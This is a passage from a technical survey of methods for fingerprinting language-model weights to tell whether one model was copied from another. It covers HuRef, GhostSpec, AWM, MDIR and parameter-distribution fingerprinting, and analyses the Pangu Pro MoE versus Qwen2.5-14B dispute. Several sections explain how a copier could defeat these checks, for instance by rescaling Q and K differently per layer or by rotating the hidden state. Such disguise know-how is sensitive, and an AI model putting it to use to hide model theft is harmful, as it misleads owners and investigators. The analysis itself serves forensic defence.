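because each R meets an Rᵀ and C meets C⁻¹. M₂ works the same way. In M₃, a re-ordering of the neurons appears once in W₁ and once, reversed, in W₂, so it cancels too.

For example, in a model whose hidden state has two numbers, Q could be the column (2, 1), K the column (1, 3), and one token's embedding (1, 2). That token's entry in M₁ is (1×2 + 2×1) × (1×1 + 2×3) = 4 × 7 = 28. If a copier swaps the two positions, multiplies Q by 10 and divides K by 10, the embedding becomes (2, 1), Q becomes (10, 20) and K becomes (0.3, 0.1). The entry is then (20 + 20) × (0.6 + 0.1) = 40 × 0.7 = 28, which is unchanged.

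For the 14 models compared with LLaMA-7B, the cosine similarity of the invariant terms was 91% to 99.95% for derived models and at most 3.2% for independent ones. The gap is slightly narrower than with raw weights, but someone who copies a model can no longer close it by rearranging the weights.

HuRef stands for "human-readable fingerprint", and its last step turns the terms into a picture of a dog. A neural network called the encoder compresses the terms into a short list of numbers that follow a bell curve, and StyleGAN2, an existing image generator, turns the list into the picture. The encoder learns to give different results for terms from different source models, and two models with the same origin should produce very similar pictures. The picture is meant to let companies publish a fingerprint while keeping their weights secret. The picture contains less information than the terms,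 and comparing pictures by eye has no known error rate. A company could also publish a picture made from another model, so the final version of *HuRef* adds a cryptographic proof.

### Singular values

HuRef needs a list of tokens that both models share. Wang, Ma and colleagues avoid this in their method, GhostSpec, by using the singular values of the products QKᵀ and VO. Any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, followed by stretching along perpendicular directions, followed by another rotation:

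M = A S Bᵀ

The singular values are the stretching factors in S. Rotating the hidden state turns QKᵀ into Rᵀ(QKᵀ)R, which changes only A and B. In the two-number example, QKᵀ has the rows (2, 6) and (1, 3) before the copier's changes, and (3, 1) and (6, 2) after them. Both matrices have one non-zero singular value, √50, or about 7.07.

Singular values should also survive fine-tuning. Wang, Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning mainly affected the directions with small singular values and left the large values, which carry most of what the model learned in pretraining, largely unchanged. They therefore keep only the largest values in each layer, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and compute the average squared difference between the two models. If the models have different numbers of layers, an algorithm pairs the layers in order so that the total difference, plus a penalty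 for each skipped layer, is as small as possible. A second version of the score compares only how the average singular value changes from layer to layer.

The team tested GhostSpec on 55 pairs of models. With the layer-by-layer score, re-ordered and rescaled copies of Llama 2-7B both scored 0.98, compared with 0.39 and 0.60 for plain cosine similarity. Two heavily pruned descendants with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters scored 0.89 and 0.90, but the unrelated OPT-6.7B still scored 0.50. The best F1 score, which combines the share of derived pairs found with the share of accusations that were correct, was 0.987. The researchers chose the threshold on the same pairs they used to calculate the F1 score, so 0.987 is probably somewhat optimistic.

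Zhang, Prasad and colleagues compress each matrix even further, to a single number. They take the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of W's singular values, sort them from smallest (λ₁) to largest (λₙ), and measure how steeply the largest half tails off:

α = 1 + k / [ln(λₙ/λₙ₋ₖ) + ln(λₙ₋₁/λₙ₋ₖ) + … + ln(λₙ₋ₖ₊₁/λₙ₋ₖ)], with k = n/2

For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, k is 2 and the sum is ln(8/2) + ln(4/2) = 2.08, so α is 1.96. Multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change the ratios, so α stays the same. Each layer has seven main matrices, so the 32 layers of Llama 2-7B give 224 values of α. To compare two models, the researchers rank each model's layers by α for each type of matrix, correlate the two rankings and average the seven correlations.

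This signature takes under six minutes to compute and only has to be computed once per model, so it is practical for sorting large collections. The researchers correctly matched 126 of 128 derived models (98.4%) to their sources, choosing from eight candidates. But in that test the true source was always among the eight. An investigator usually has to decide whether a suspect model comes from a given source model at all, and the scores for derived and unrelated models overlap. The table shows the paper's results for Llama 2-7B.

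| Compared model | Relation to Llama 2-7B | GhostSpec | Spectral signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | Derived | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B | Derived | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2-7B, 50% of weights pruned | Derived | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2-7B, 70% of weights pruned | Derived | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-7B | Independent | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | Independent | 0.91 | 0.72 |
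| Qwen1.5-7B | Independent | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Independent | 0.19 | 0.66 |

With either method, the original LLaMA scores higher than some genuine descendants of Llama 2. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input but not in which directions, and two models with similar designs and training can have similar singular values. Discarding the directions makes these fingerprints immune to rotation but removes much of the evidence that would distinguish independent models.

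Another weakness of the single-number signature is that it uses each matrix separately rather than products of matrices. A copier could double some columns of V and halve the matching rows of O. The product VO would stay the same, so GhostSpec would be unaffected, but the eigenvalues for both V and O would change. The paper's tests instead multiplied whole matrices by a constant, which does not change α.

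SELF, a similar method by Zhang and Zheng, extracts singular values and eigenvalues from the attention weights and trains a neural network to detect whether two fingerprints match. It uses no prompts, so a dishonest claimant cannot choose prompts that favour their claim, but its error rate depends on how well the network's training examples represent real cases. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares spectral fingerprints with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score explained in the section on internal representations. When each fingerprint is a single row of numbers, CKA ignores the sign of the correlation between them, so two models with exactly opposite patterns would count as a perfect match.

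### AWM's matching of positions

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, keep the directions and undo the disguise instead. Their method has two steps:

1. Take the tokens that both vocabularies contain. For each of the n positions in the hidden state, list the values that these tokens' embeddings have there, and compute the cosine similarity between every position in one model and every position in the other. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, ignoring signs. A negative similarity within a pair means that the copier flipped the sign.
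2. Re-order the source model's Q and K matrices according to this pairing, and compare them with the suspect model's, layer by layer. The score is a version of CKA, which depends only on how the rows of each matrix relate to one another. Rotations inside the attention heads therefore have no effect on it.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues tested 60 derived pairs, ten for each of six kinds of change, and 90 pairs of independent models. No independent pair scored above 1.5%, and every derived pair scored higher than that. Each comparison took less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

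HuRef did much worse on models with long continued pretraining, finding only half of them at a false positive rate of 1%. Qwen2.5-Coder had the most extra training, with Alibaba training it on another 5.5 trillion tokens. Its similarity to the model it was derived from was 0.57 standard deviations above the average for independent pairs with HuRef, and 135 with AWM. The AWM figure corresponds to a similarity of about 38%.

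The model that came closest to being misclassified was a one-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama 3-8B. Its similarity works out at about 4%, so the perfect result depends on a gap between 1.5% and 4%. The 90 independent pairs also come from only 20 models, too few to establish a very low false positive rate.

AWM covers fewer disguises than its test results suggest. Zeng, Chen and colleagues argue that normalisation permits only re-ordering, sign flips and uniform scaling of the hidden state, but this seems to assume that the normalisation gains stay in place. If a copier moves them into the next matrices and applies a general rotation, each position in the suspect model becomes a mixture of all the original ones, and the first step can no longer pair positions between the two models. The second step relies on CKA, which *AttnDiff* (2026) notes is unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling,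 but not in general by scaling some columns more than others. A copier could therefore lower the score by enlarging some pairs of columns in Q and shrinking the same pairs in K.

The next table lists the transformations that each method's formula cancels or undoes, assuming the investigator has treated the gains the same way in both models. "Not used" means the method ignores that part of the model, so changes there cannot affect its result.

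| Method | Re-ordered hidden state | Any rotation of the hidden state | Changes inside attention heads | Re-ordered neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine similarity | No | No | No | No |
| HuRef | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GhostSpec | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not used |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | Yes | Only rotation and uniform scaling | Yes |
| AWM | Yes | No | Only rotation and uniform scaling | Not used |

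### MDIR

All of these methods produce a similarity score. Zhang and Goldstein designed Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction (MDIR) to produce a p-value instead. Like AWM, MDIR starts from the embeddings, but it looks for the best rotation first and then for a re-ordering.

Let E and E′ be the two models' embedding matrices, with one row for each token that both vocabularies contain. If the suspect model is a rotated copy with some further training, E′ is roughly E times a rotation. The rotation that fits best comes from a formula called the polar decomposition:

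A = EᵀE′

Ũ = A(AᵀA)^(−1/2)

In terms of singular values, A is a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and Ũ is what remains after removing the stretch.

Suppose three tokens have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A copier swaps the two coordinates of each embedding and doubles every number, which gives (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2). The matrix A then has the rows (2, 4) and (4, 2), and Ũ has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which represent the swap without the doubling.

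The investigator then searches for the permutation P (a re-ordering of the positions) that agrees best with Ũ. The measure of agreement is the trace

c = Tr(PŨᵀ)

which adds up n entries of Ũ, one from each row and each column. For an exact copy, with or without re-ordering, c equals n. In the example it is 2. For two unrelated models, Zhang and Goldstein assume that Ũ is a rotation drawn uniformly at random. Its entries are then small, and for any one permutation the trace is close to a standard normal variable, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability that it reaches c is at most about e^(−c²/2).

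But the investigator picks the best of all n! permutations, which gives chance n! opportunities. Multiplying the probability by n! allows for this, and taking natural logarithms gives the bound

log p ≤ log(n!) − c²/2

The first term grows only slightly faster than n. For related models, c grows in proportion to n, so c²/2 grows with n² and soon dominates.

### A model with a new tokenizer

To test the bound, Zhang and Goldstein deleted the embedding matrix, which MDIR examines, from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model whose hidden state has 896 positions. They replaced it with a matrix of zeros for a different tokenizer with about 50,000 tokens. They then trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens of web text and ran MDIR during training.

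| Training tokens | Trace c | Positions paired correctly (of 896) | Bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | 110 | Not significant |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 828 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | 896 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 896 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ |

The natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,199. In the first row, the trace is 94.5, so c²/2 is 4,465 and the bound on log p is 5,199 − 4,465 = 734. This is no evidence, because a probability cannot be above 1. In the last row, the trace is 325.9, so c²/2 is 53,105 and the bound on log p is −47,906. Dividing by 2.3026 converts this to a power of ten, about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁵. The paper gives 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ and differs only because the published trace is rounded.

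The result becomes significant once c exceeds about 102. A random rotation comes close to that because the search picks out large entries. The largest of 896 random entries in a row averages about 0.107, so the best permutation could give a trace of up to about 96 by chance.

Even so, the first row contains evidence that the bound does not account for. A random permutation leaves one position in its original place on average, and the probability that it leaves 110 or more is at most 1/110!, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁸. An investigator could use this count whenever the copier has not re-ordered the hidden state.

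The new embeddings came to align with the old ones because the rest of the network was still set up for input in the original arrangement. Replacing the tokenizer therefore hides a model's origin only briefly, unless the copier also rotates the rest of the network.

### The assumption behind the p-value

A figure like 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ is the probability of a trace this high if Ũ is a uniformly random rotation, not the probability that the suspect model is independent. It is meaningful only if independent models produce a Ũ with that distribution.

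Zhang and Goldstein prove that Ũ is uniformly random if one of the embedding matrices consists of independent Gaussian random numbers. That condition describes a model before training, but investigators compare trained models. Two trained models have learned the same language, so the embedding of "cat" probably lies near that of "dog" in both.

Their discussion of training suggests a better justification. If the training algorithm treats all directions in the hidden state alike, rotating the starting weights rotates the finished model in the same way. Random starting weights have no preferred orientation, so the finished model would have a random orientation too. Two independent models could then have learned exactly the same things and still be randomly rotated relative to each other.

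Some training algorithms have this property, including plain gradient descent and the newer Muon. The widely used AdamW does not, because it sets the step size for each weight separately. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge this, but they expect training with AdamW to behave similarly in practice and point to their strong results on models trained with it.

AdamW might give a few positions special roles in every model, for instance by letting their values grow unusually large. These positions would differ between independent models, but the search over permutations would pair them up, and each pair could add as much as 1 to the trace. With 896 positions, a few dozen such pairs might raise an unrelated model's trace above 102, but a trace of 325.9 would require more than 200 pairs.

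The paper's experiments show a hint of such shared structure. Between models with different random starting weights, the embeddings showed no pattern, but the matrices that align the attention weights had visible blocks. The p-values were still insignificant. Rotary position embedding is a likely cause of the blocks, because it gives the same dimensions in a head the same rotation speed in every model.

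The exponent should therefore not be taken literally, but the gap between related and unrelated models is real. On LeaFBench, the benchmark from Shao and colleagues, any threshold between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ gave entirely correct verdicts. A cautious investigator can therefore choose a threshold far below 0.001 with almost no downside. Past a certain point, ordinary mistakes, such as uploading the wrong file or mislabelling a model, matter much more than chance. The probability of such a mistake is far greater than 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

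### Noise, seeds and layers

Zhang and Goldstein also added random noise to the embeddings of two models. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2-3B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Noise relative to the weights | Trace, as a share of its maximum | Cosine similarity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 54.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.958 | 51.3% |
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.707 | 26.0% |
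| 3 | 0.931 | 0.316 | 24.9% |

Noise as large as the weights reduced the model to guessing but hardly affected the trace. Cosine similarity fell to 0.707, or 1/√2, because half of the list's squared length was now noise. Noise affects MDIR less because A sums products over all the shared tokens, and noise that differs from token to token mostly averages out. The experiment rules out noise as a disguise, but a serious copier would be unlikely to use it anyway because it ruins the model.

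MDIR detects shared starting weights rather than shared training data. It was tested on four models with 291 million parameters, which combined two seeds for the starting weights with two datasets (general web text and mathematics). Models with the same seed matched clearly even when trained on different datasets, while models with different seeds didn't match even when trained on the same data.

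Once MDIR has aligned the hidden states, the same calculation can pair individual layers. SOLAR-10.7B is a 48-layer model whose developers stacked the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B on the last 24 and trained the result. Zhang and Goldstein recovered this arrangement from the V matrices alone. They also found that the 16 layers of Llama 3.2-1B came from layers 0 to 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 23, 26 and 29 to 31 of Llama 3.1-8B. For these two Llama models, the embeddings gave a bound of 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸, although pruning had removed half of the hidden positions. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models developed separately, showed no significant match.

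A copier can still defeat the embedding test by applying a general rotation to the hidden state, after which Ũ no longer resembles a permutation. Zhang and Goldstein then use Ũ to undo the rotation and look for matches in the attention and feed-forward matrices. This should work if the copier left those parts in their original order. However, Zhang and Goldstein cannot guarantee recovery of an arbitrary invertible change to V and O, and they acknowledge that some combinations of disguises may escape detection.

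MDIR also cannot arrange related models in a family tree. The test treats the two models symmetrically, so a match doesn't show which one came first. Given three related models, Zhang and Goldstein cannot say whether the third is closer to the first or the second, or what their common ancestor looked like. The layer pairing sometimes shows which model came first. SOLAR contains 16 of Mistral's layers twice, which is easy to explain if SOLAR came from Mistral and very hard to explain if Mistral came from SOLAR. Two ordinary fine-tunes with the same number of layers provide no such clue, so an investigator has to rely on release dates and training records.

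## The spread of attention weights across layers

A much simpler way to compare weights is to measure how widely the entries of each attention weight matrix are spread, as a single number, and track that number across layers. The attention weight matrices are the learned weights Q, K, V and O in the model file. Some papers, including *AttnDiff*, call attention maps "attention matrices", but this method does not use those maps.

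Yoon, Chun and colleagues introduced the method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (July 2025) as "parameter distribution fingerprinting", which later papers shorten to PDF. They used it to accuse Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

### From weights to curves

For each layer, the investigator computes the standard deviation of all N entries of Q:

σ = √([(w₁ − w̄)² + (w₂ − w̄)² + … + (w_N − w̄)²] / N)

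where w̄ is the average entry. This gives a sequence with one number per layer, and K, V and O give three more. The investigator then standardises each sequence, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation, so that only the shape of the curve is left. The similarity of two models is the correlation between their matching sequences. It is 1 for curves of the same shape and −1 for mirror images.

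Take two models with five layers each, and measure the spread of Q in hundredths:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, spread | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Model A, standardised | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Model B, spread | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Model B, standardised | −1.37 | −0.91 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.37 |

The correlation is the average product of the two standardised rows:

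(1.93 + 0.65 + 0.33 + 0 + 1.93) / 5 = 0.97

Model B's weights are about twice as widely spread as model A's, but standardising removes that difference.

If one model has fewer layers, the investigator lengthens its sequence by linear interpolation between neighbouring values. For example, a three-layer model with spreads of 2, 5 and 6 becomes 2, 3.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, which has a correlation of 0.92 with model A. Two of those five values are interpolated, so the comparison uses less evidence than it appears to.

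Yoon and colleagues prefer the attention matrices because upcycling can alter the feed-forward matrices directly and because a copier can easily change a model's biases and normalisation gains.

### The case against Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. It is a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters. Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), describes a design that sorts the experts into groups, so that the devices running them share the work more evenly. Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, which means it uses all its weights for every token. On 4 July, Yoon's group, which calls itself HonestAGI, posted its paper on the code-sharing site GitHub with these correlations between the two models:

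| Matrix | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Q | 0.867 |
| K | 0.928 |
| V | 0.939 |
| O | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

In a comparison of twelve models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. Within the Qwen family they ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had very similar curves for the spread of their feed-forward weights.

The group later added more comparisons to its project page. After the original page disappeared, sweetsky123 re-uploaded it in *LLM Fingerprint*. One comparison looks at biases, which are constants that a model adds to each query, key and value. Qwen models had them up to version 2.5, while most other open models had dropped them. Pangu also has them, and their spread follows nearly the same curve as in Qwen2.5-14B, including a spike in the early layers. The two models' curves for the normalisation gains before attention also matched closely.

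The group also ran the models on about eight million tokens of public text and found that the size of their hidden states grew similarly from layer to layer. This adds little because, as the page notes, such growth is common in models of this type.

The argument that Huawei copied Qwen depends on four claims:

1. The two models' curves are more alike than those of independent models.
2. A shared architecture or training recipe does not explain the likeness.
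3. A derived model's curves can survive upcycling and trillions of tokens of further training.
4. Qwen2.5-14B came first.

Nobody disputes the release dates, which are about nine months apart. The other claims need more support than the paper gives them.

### How alike independent models are

The range of 0.3 to 0.7 comes from a narrow sample. Yoon and colleagues list 14 models in their experimental set-up. Nine are Alibaba's, three are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (one fine-tuned by NVIDIA), and the other two are OLMoE, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pangu. Only three organisations pretrained the 13 models other than Pangu, which is too few to show how often separate developers end up with similar curves.

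The Qwen figures weaken the case further. Models of different sizes usually start from separate random weights. If Alibaba's did, a correlation of 0.9 can arise without copying. Pangu's average of 0.927 is barely higher, and its figure for Q is lower. But Alibaba's models share a team and probably much of their training data, which Huawei did not have, so an independent Huawei model should resemble Qwen2.5-14B less than another Qwen model does.

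The four correlations are also not equally informative. The group acknowledges on its project page that some models overlap in V and O, the two matrices where Pangu's correlations are highest. The Q and K correlations may therefore be more informative.

Short, smooth curves can correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. A straight line with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a correlation of 0.90 with model A in the example above, because both rise. Real curves are longer, but neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, which makes strong chance correlations more likely. Two unrelated sequences of 48 independent numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.15, positive or negative. For two unrelated random walks of that length, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, the typical correlation is about 0.5, again positive or negative.

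Yoon and colleagues used p-values to assess their correlations, but the standard formula treats each layer as an independent observation. If Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers were independent, an unrelated model would reach a correlation of 0.927 about once in 6 × 10²⁰ comparisons. If the curve had only as much independent variation as six points, it would happen about once in 250. The true figure depends on how smooth the curves are and how much of their shape is common to all models, and Yoon and colleagues estimated neither.

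A proper test needs a null distribution, the range of scores that independent models would produce. Zhu and colleagues simulate one with little computation by making many altered copies of a model's weights, for instance by re-ordering its neurons. Training would have been just as likely to produce these copies as the real weights. They then check whether the real pair of models scores higher than pairs made from the copies. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, this test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs.

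That approach does not work for the standard-deviation fingerprint because re-ordering a matrix leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so every copy would score exactly the same as the original. The only direct way to find the null distribution is to measure many models known to be independent. The 21 models included nine that their developers had trained independently, and comparing their curves would have been a useful start because it holds the architecture constant.

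### Architecture and training recipe

Before training, the curves are almost flat. Developers usually draw the starting weights for a given type of matrix with the same standard deviation in every layer, often 0.02. A matrix with 5,120 rows and columns has 26 million entries, so chance changes its measured standard deviation by only about 0.01%. The final shape therefore comes from training, and the random seed has little direct influence on it.

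MDIR, by contrast, detects the random arrangement of hidden-state positions that a model inherits from its starting weights. The standard deviation of a matrix does not reflect that arrangement because it does not depend on where the entries are. Two developers who use the same architecture, similar data and similar training settings could therefore get similar curves from different random starting weights.

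The twelve-model comparison suggests that this happens to some extent. Most correlations between independent models were between 0.3 and 0.7, whereas about half would be negative if the models had nothing in common. This points to a general trend in how the spread of attention weights changes with depth.

GhostSpec and the spectral signatures also reduce each layer to a few numbers and have the same problem. They gave high scores to LLaMA-7B and Llama 2-7B, even though the two models are independent.

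Yoon and colleagues argue that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had different architectures, data and hardware. However, the main architectural difference is in the feed-forward layers, where Pangu has experts. The attention layers are more alike, and both models have the same unusual biases there. Huawei could have adopted those biases from published code without using Alibaba's weights, but that would not explain why the bias values follow the same curve in both models.

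The paper's control for the feed-forward weights is also weak. The researchers compare Qwen2.5-14B with Qwen2-57B-A14B, find clear differences, and take these as the normal variation between independently developed models. But the two models differ in generation, size and depth as well as starting weights. A better control would be two models trained with the same recipe from different seeds, which the experiments don't include.

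### What the known descendants show

The researchers checked the method on models whose origins are public. NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1-70B had almost exactly the same curves as the original. OpenR1-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, two reasoning models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, also kept its curves.

The closest parallel to the Pangu case is Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba openly made by upcycling a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters. Its attention curves are very similar to those of the dense model, which shows that they can persist through upcycling. The paper shows this in a plot but gives no correlation to compare with Pangu's 0.927.

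The four successful checks show that derived models tend to have similar curves. An accusation requires evidence that models with similar curves tend to be derived. That depends on how often independent models also have similar curves, which these checks did not measure.

None of them involved training on the scale of Pangu's either. Huawei reports 13 trillion tokens, though Yoon and colleagues give 15 trillion in their conclusion. They present Pangu as proof that the fingerprint survives this much training, but the argument is circular because it assumes that Pangu came from Qwen.

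They also find it significant that the correlation rises from Q to O, because output matrices usually change most in further training. If that is right, a derived model should match its source least on O. Pangu matches Qwen best on O, which counts against their explanation.

The paper warns that the method may fail for models with fewer than a billion parameters because smaller matrices give less reliable standard deviations. Sampling error is unlikely to be the reason, since it is only about 0.07% of the standard deviation even for a matrix with a million entries. The number of layers limits the method much more, and small models often have fewer layers.

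### Disguises that change the curves

The curves withstand some of the function-preserving transformations described earlier, but not all of them.

| Change to the weights | Effect on the curves |
|---|---|
| Re-ordering the hidden state or the attention heads | None |
| Rotating the hidden state | Almost none |
| Multiplying Q by the same number in every layer, and dividing K by it | None, because standardising removes it |
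| Multiplying Q by a different number in each layer, and dividing K by it | Can change the Q and K curves completely |
| Moving the normalisation gains into Q, K and V | Changes those three curves unless the investigator treats both models alike |

Re-ordering has no effect because a standard deviation does not depend on the order of the numbers. Rotation has little effect because it keeps the sum of the squared entries the same, and the average entry stays close to zero in a large matrix.

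A copier can disguise a copy by scaling its layers differently. In an exact copy of model A, the spreads of Q are 2, 3, 5, 4 and 6. The copier multiplies Q by 3 and divides K by 3 in the first layer, then does the reverse in the last layer. QKᵀ is unchanged, so the copy's replies stay the same (any biases need the same scaling). But the spreads of Q become 6, 3, 5, 4 and 2, and their correlation with the original falls from 1 to −0.6. The same method works for V and O, takes seconds and needs no training.

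Yoon and colleagues describe their method as robust to rescaling, but this is true only if every layer is rescaled by the same factor. An investigator could remove this limitation by measuring the spread of the products QKᵀ and VO, since opposite changes to the two matrices cancel in their product.

This weakness can hide a real copy, but it would not cause a false match in an honest comparison. A dishonest claimant could forge part of a match by rescaling the layers of their own model to give Q and V almost any curves, including those of somebody else's model. K and O would then change in the opposite direction, so the claimant could not choose all four curves freely.

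### Huawei's reply

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab responded on 5 July that Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had made "key innovations in architecture design and technical features", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab described it as the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch.

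The lab did acknowledge that some basic components drew on open-source practice and included code from other open models, according to Taibo's *Suspected of "plagiarizing" Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Huawei Pangu team responds officially*. This answers one of the accusations, which critics based on the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Pangu's code (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen*, TMTPost). Huawei replied that it follows open-source licences and marks copyright clearly. The copyright notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, but it isn't evidence of where the weights came from.

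The TMTPost article also reports that commenters on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, argued that standard deviations are not enough to establish that two models are similar. They were right about the method on its own, because it lacks a null distribution. Alibaba had not commented when the article appeared on 7 July.

ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, lists a report that a former employee had accused Huawei of reusing elements of Qwen. HonestAGI said that several people claiming to belong to the Pangu team had confirmed its suspicion and alleged that an unreleased model, Pangu Ultra MoE, was very similar to DeepSeek-V3. The group admitted that it could not verify the messages or the senders' identities.

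### MDIR's test of the same pair

Much stronger evidence came in August 2025 from a method that does not use standard deviations. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, the first version of the MDIR paper, compared the embeddings of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B. (This is Ruichong Zhang, later the co-author of Zhang and Goldstein, and not the journalist.)

Pangu's tokenizer has 153,376 tokens and Qwen's has 151,665. HonestAGI suspected that Huawei had changed the vocabulary to conceal the model's origin, though developers also change vocabularies for ordinary reasons. Zhang found that the two vocabularies share 101,486 tokens and used those tokens' embeddings to align the hidden states.

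The trace, which measures how well the positions pair up, was 3,862. Qwen2.5-14B's hidden state has 5,120 positions, so this is about 75% of the maximum. A trace above about 278 would have been significant. The resulting bound on the p-value is 10⁻³²²²³⁷³.

As with MDIR's other results, the exponent should not be taken literally. Zhang acknowledges that limited numerical precision could distort the trace and, in a bad case, halve it. But even a trace of 1,931 would give a bound of about 10⁻⁷⁹³⁰⁰⁰.

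Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which was openly upcycled from a 1.8-billion-parameter model, provides a more useful comparison. Zhang and Goldstein report a bound of 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹ for this pair, which corresponds to a trace of about 63% of the maximum with 2,048 positions. Pangu's embeddings therefore align more closely with Qwen2.5-14B's than the upcycled model's embeddings do with those of its source.

A similar training recipe is a poor explanation for this result, because it could give two models similar curves but would not normally make thousands of individual positions in their hidden states correspond one to one. In Zhang's control experiment, models trained on the same data from different seeds did not match.

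Zhang reports similarly low p-values for the attention matrices and the feed-forward weights, so reuse of the embeddings alone would not explain everything either. The feed-forward comparison used Pangu's shared expert, the part of the mixture that processes every token. Its p-values deserve less trust because, as Zhang notes, independently trained models may develop similar neurons.

Zhang concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B. MDIR cannot show which model came first, so the direction of copying has to be inferred from the release dates. Zhang also classed the case as "comprehensive obfuscation", a combination of changes such as upcycling, further training and transformations of the weights. However, comparing weights cannot show whether anyone made those changes to hide the model's origin. The later paper by Zhang and Goldstein lists Pangu only as a model of unclear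 origin.

The correlations are easy to check, because both models' weights are public and the calculation takes a few lines of code. On their own, the correlations justify suspicion and further tests. The alignment of the embeddings is strong evidence that the two models share weights, and it contradicts Huawei's account of training from scratch. Huawei's training records would allow a direct test of that account. If the company started from its own random weights, the earliest saved versions of Pangu should show no alignment with Qwen2.5-14B.

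## Comparing internal representations with kernels

Comparing weights only requires reading two model files. An investigator with white-box access can also run both models on the same text and compare their hidden states. Further training may change a derived model's weights a lot, but the model may still represent text in much the same way as its source.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed REEF, the best-known method of this kind. They began with a simpler idea.

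### Classifiers trained on hidden states

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues paired each question with a true answer and with a false one, ran Llama 2-7B on each question-answer pair, and trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using only the hidden states at layer 18.

The classifier was right 80% of the time on Llama 2-7B itself and 74% to 76% of the time on four derived models. It was right 45% to 51% of the time on four independent models, where guessing would give 50%.

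Independent models probably also separate true answers from false ones, but along a different direction in the hidden state. The classifier only works on models that inherited Llama 2's arrangement of positions, so it is easily defeated by re-ordering the hidden state, which scrambles the classifier's input without changing the model's replies. The classifier also needs hidden states of a fixed length, so it cannot take both Llama 2-7B's, which have 4,096 positions, and those of its pruned descendant Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, which have 2,560.

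REEF avoids both problems by comparing how close together or far apart a set of inputs are in each model's representations, instead of comparing the raw numbers directly.

### Centred kernel alignment

REEF's score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which takes four steps to compute:

1. Run both models on the same m inputs. Write the suspect model's hidden states at one layer as the rows of a matrix X, and the source model's as the rows of Y.
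2. Centre both matrices by subtracting the average row from every row.
3. Compute the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry in row i and column j of K is the dot product of the hidden states for inputs i and j. Both tables have m rows and m columns, however long the hidden states are.
4. Treat each table as one long list and compute the cosine similarity:

CKA = (K₁₁L₁₁ + K₁₂L₁₂ + … + KₘₘLₘₘ) / (|K| × |L|)

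where |K| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The function that fills the tables is called the kernel. Here it is the dot product, or linear kernel.

Suppose there are three inputs, and each hidden state is a single number. Model A gives (−1, 0, 1), model B gives (−2, 0, 2) and model C gives (1, −2, 1). Each list already averages zero, so centring changes nothing.

| Model | First row of table | Second row | Third row | Size of table |
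|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | 2 |
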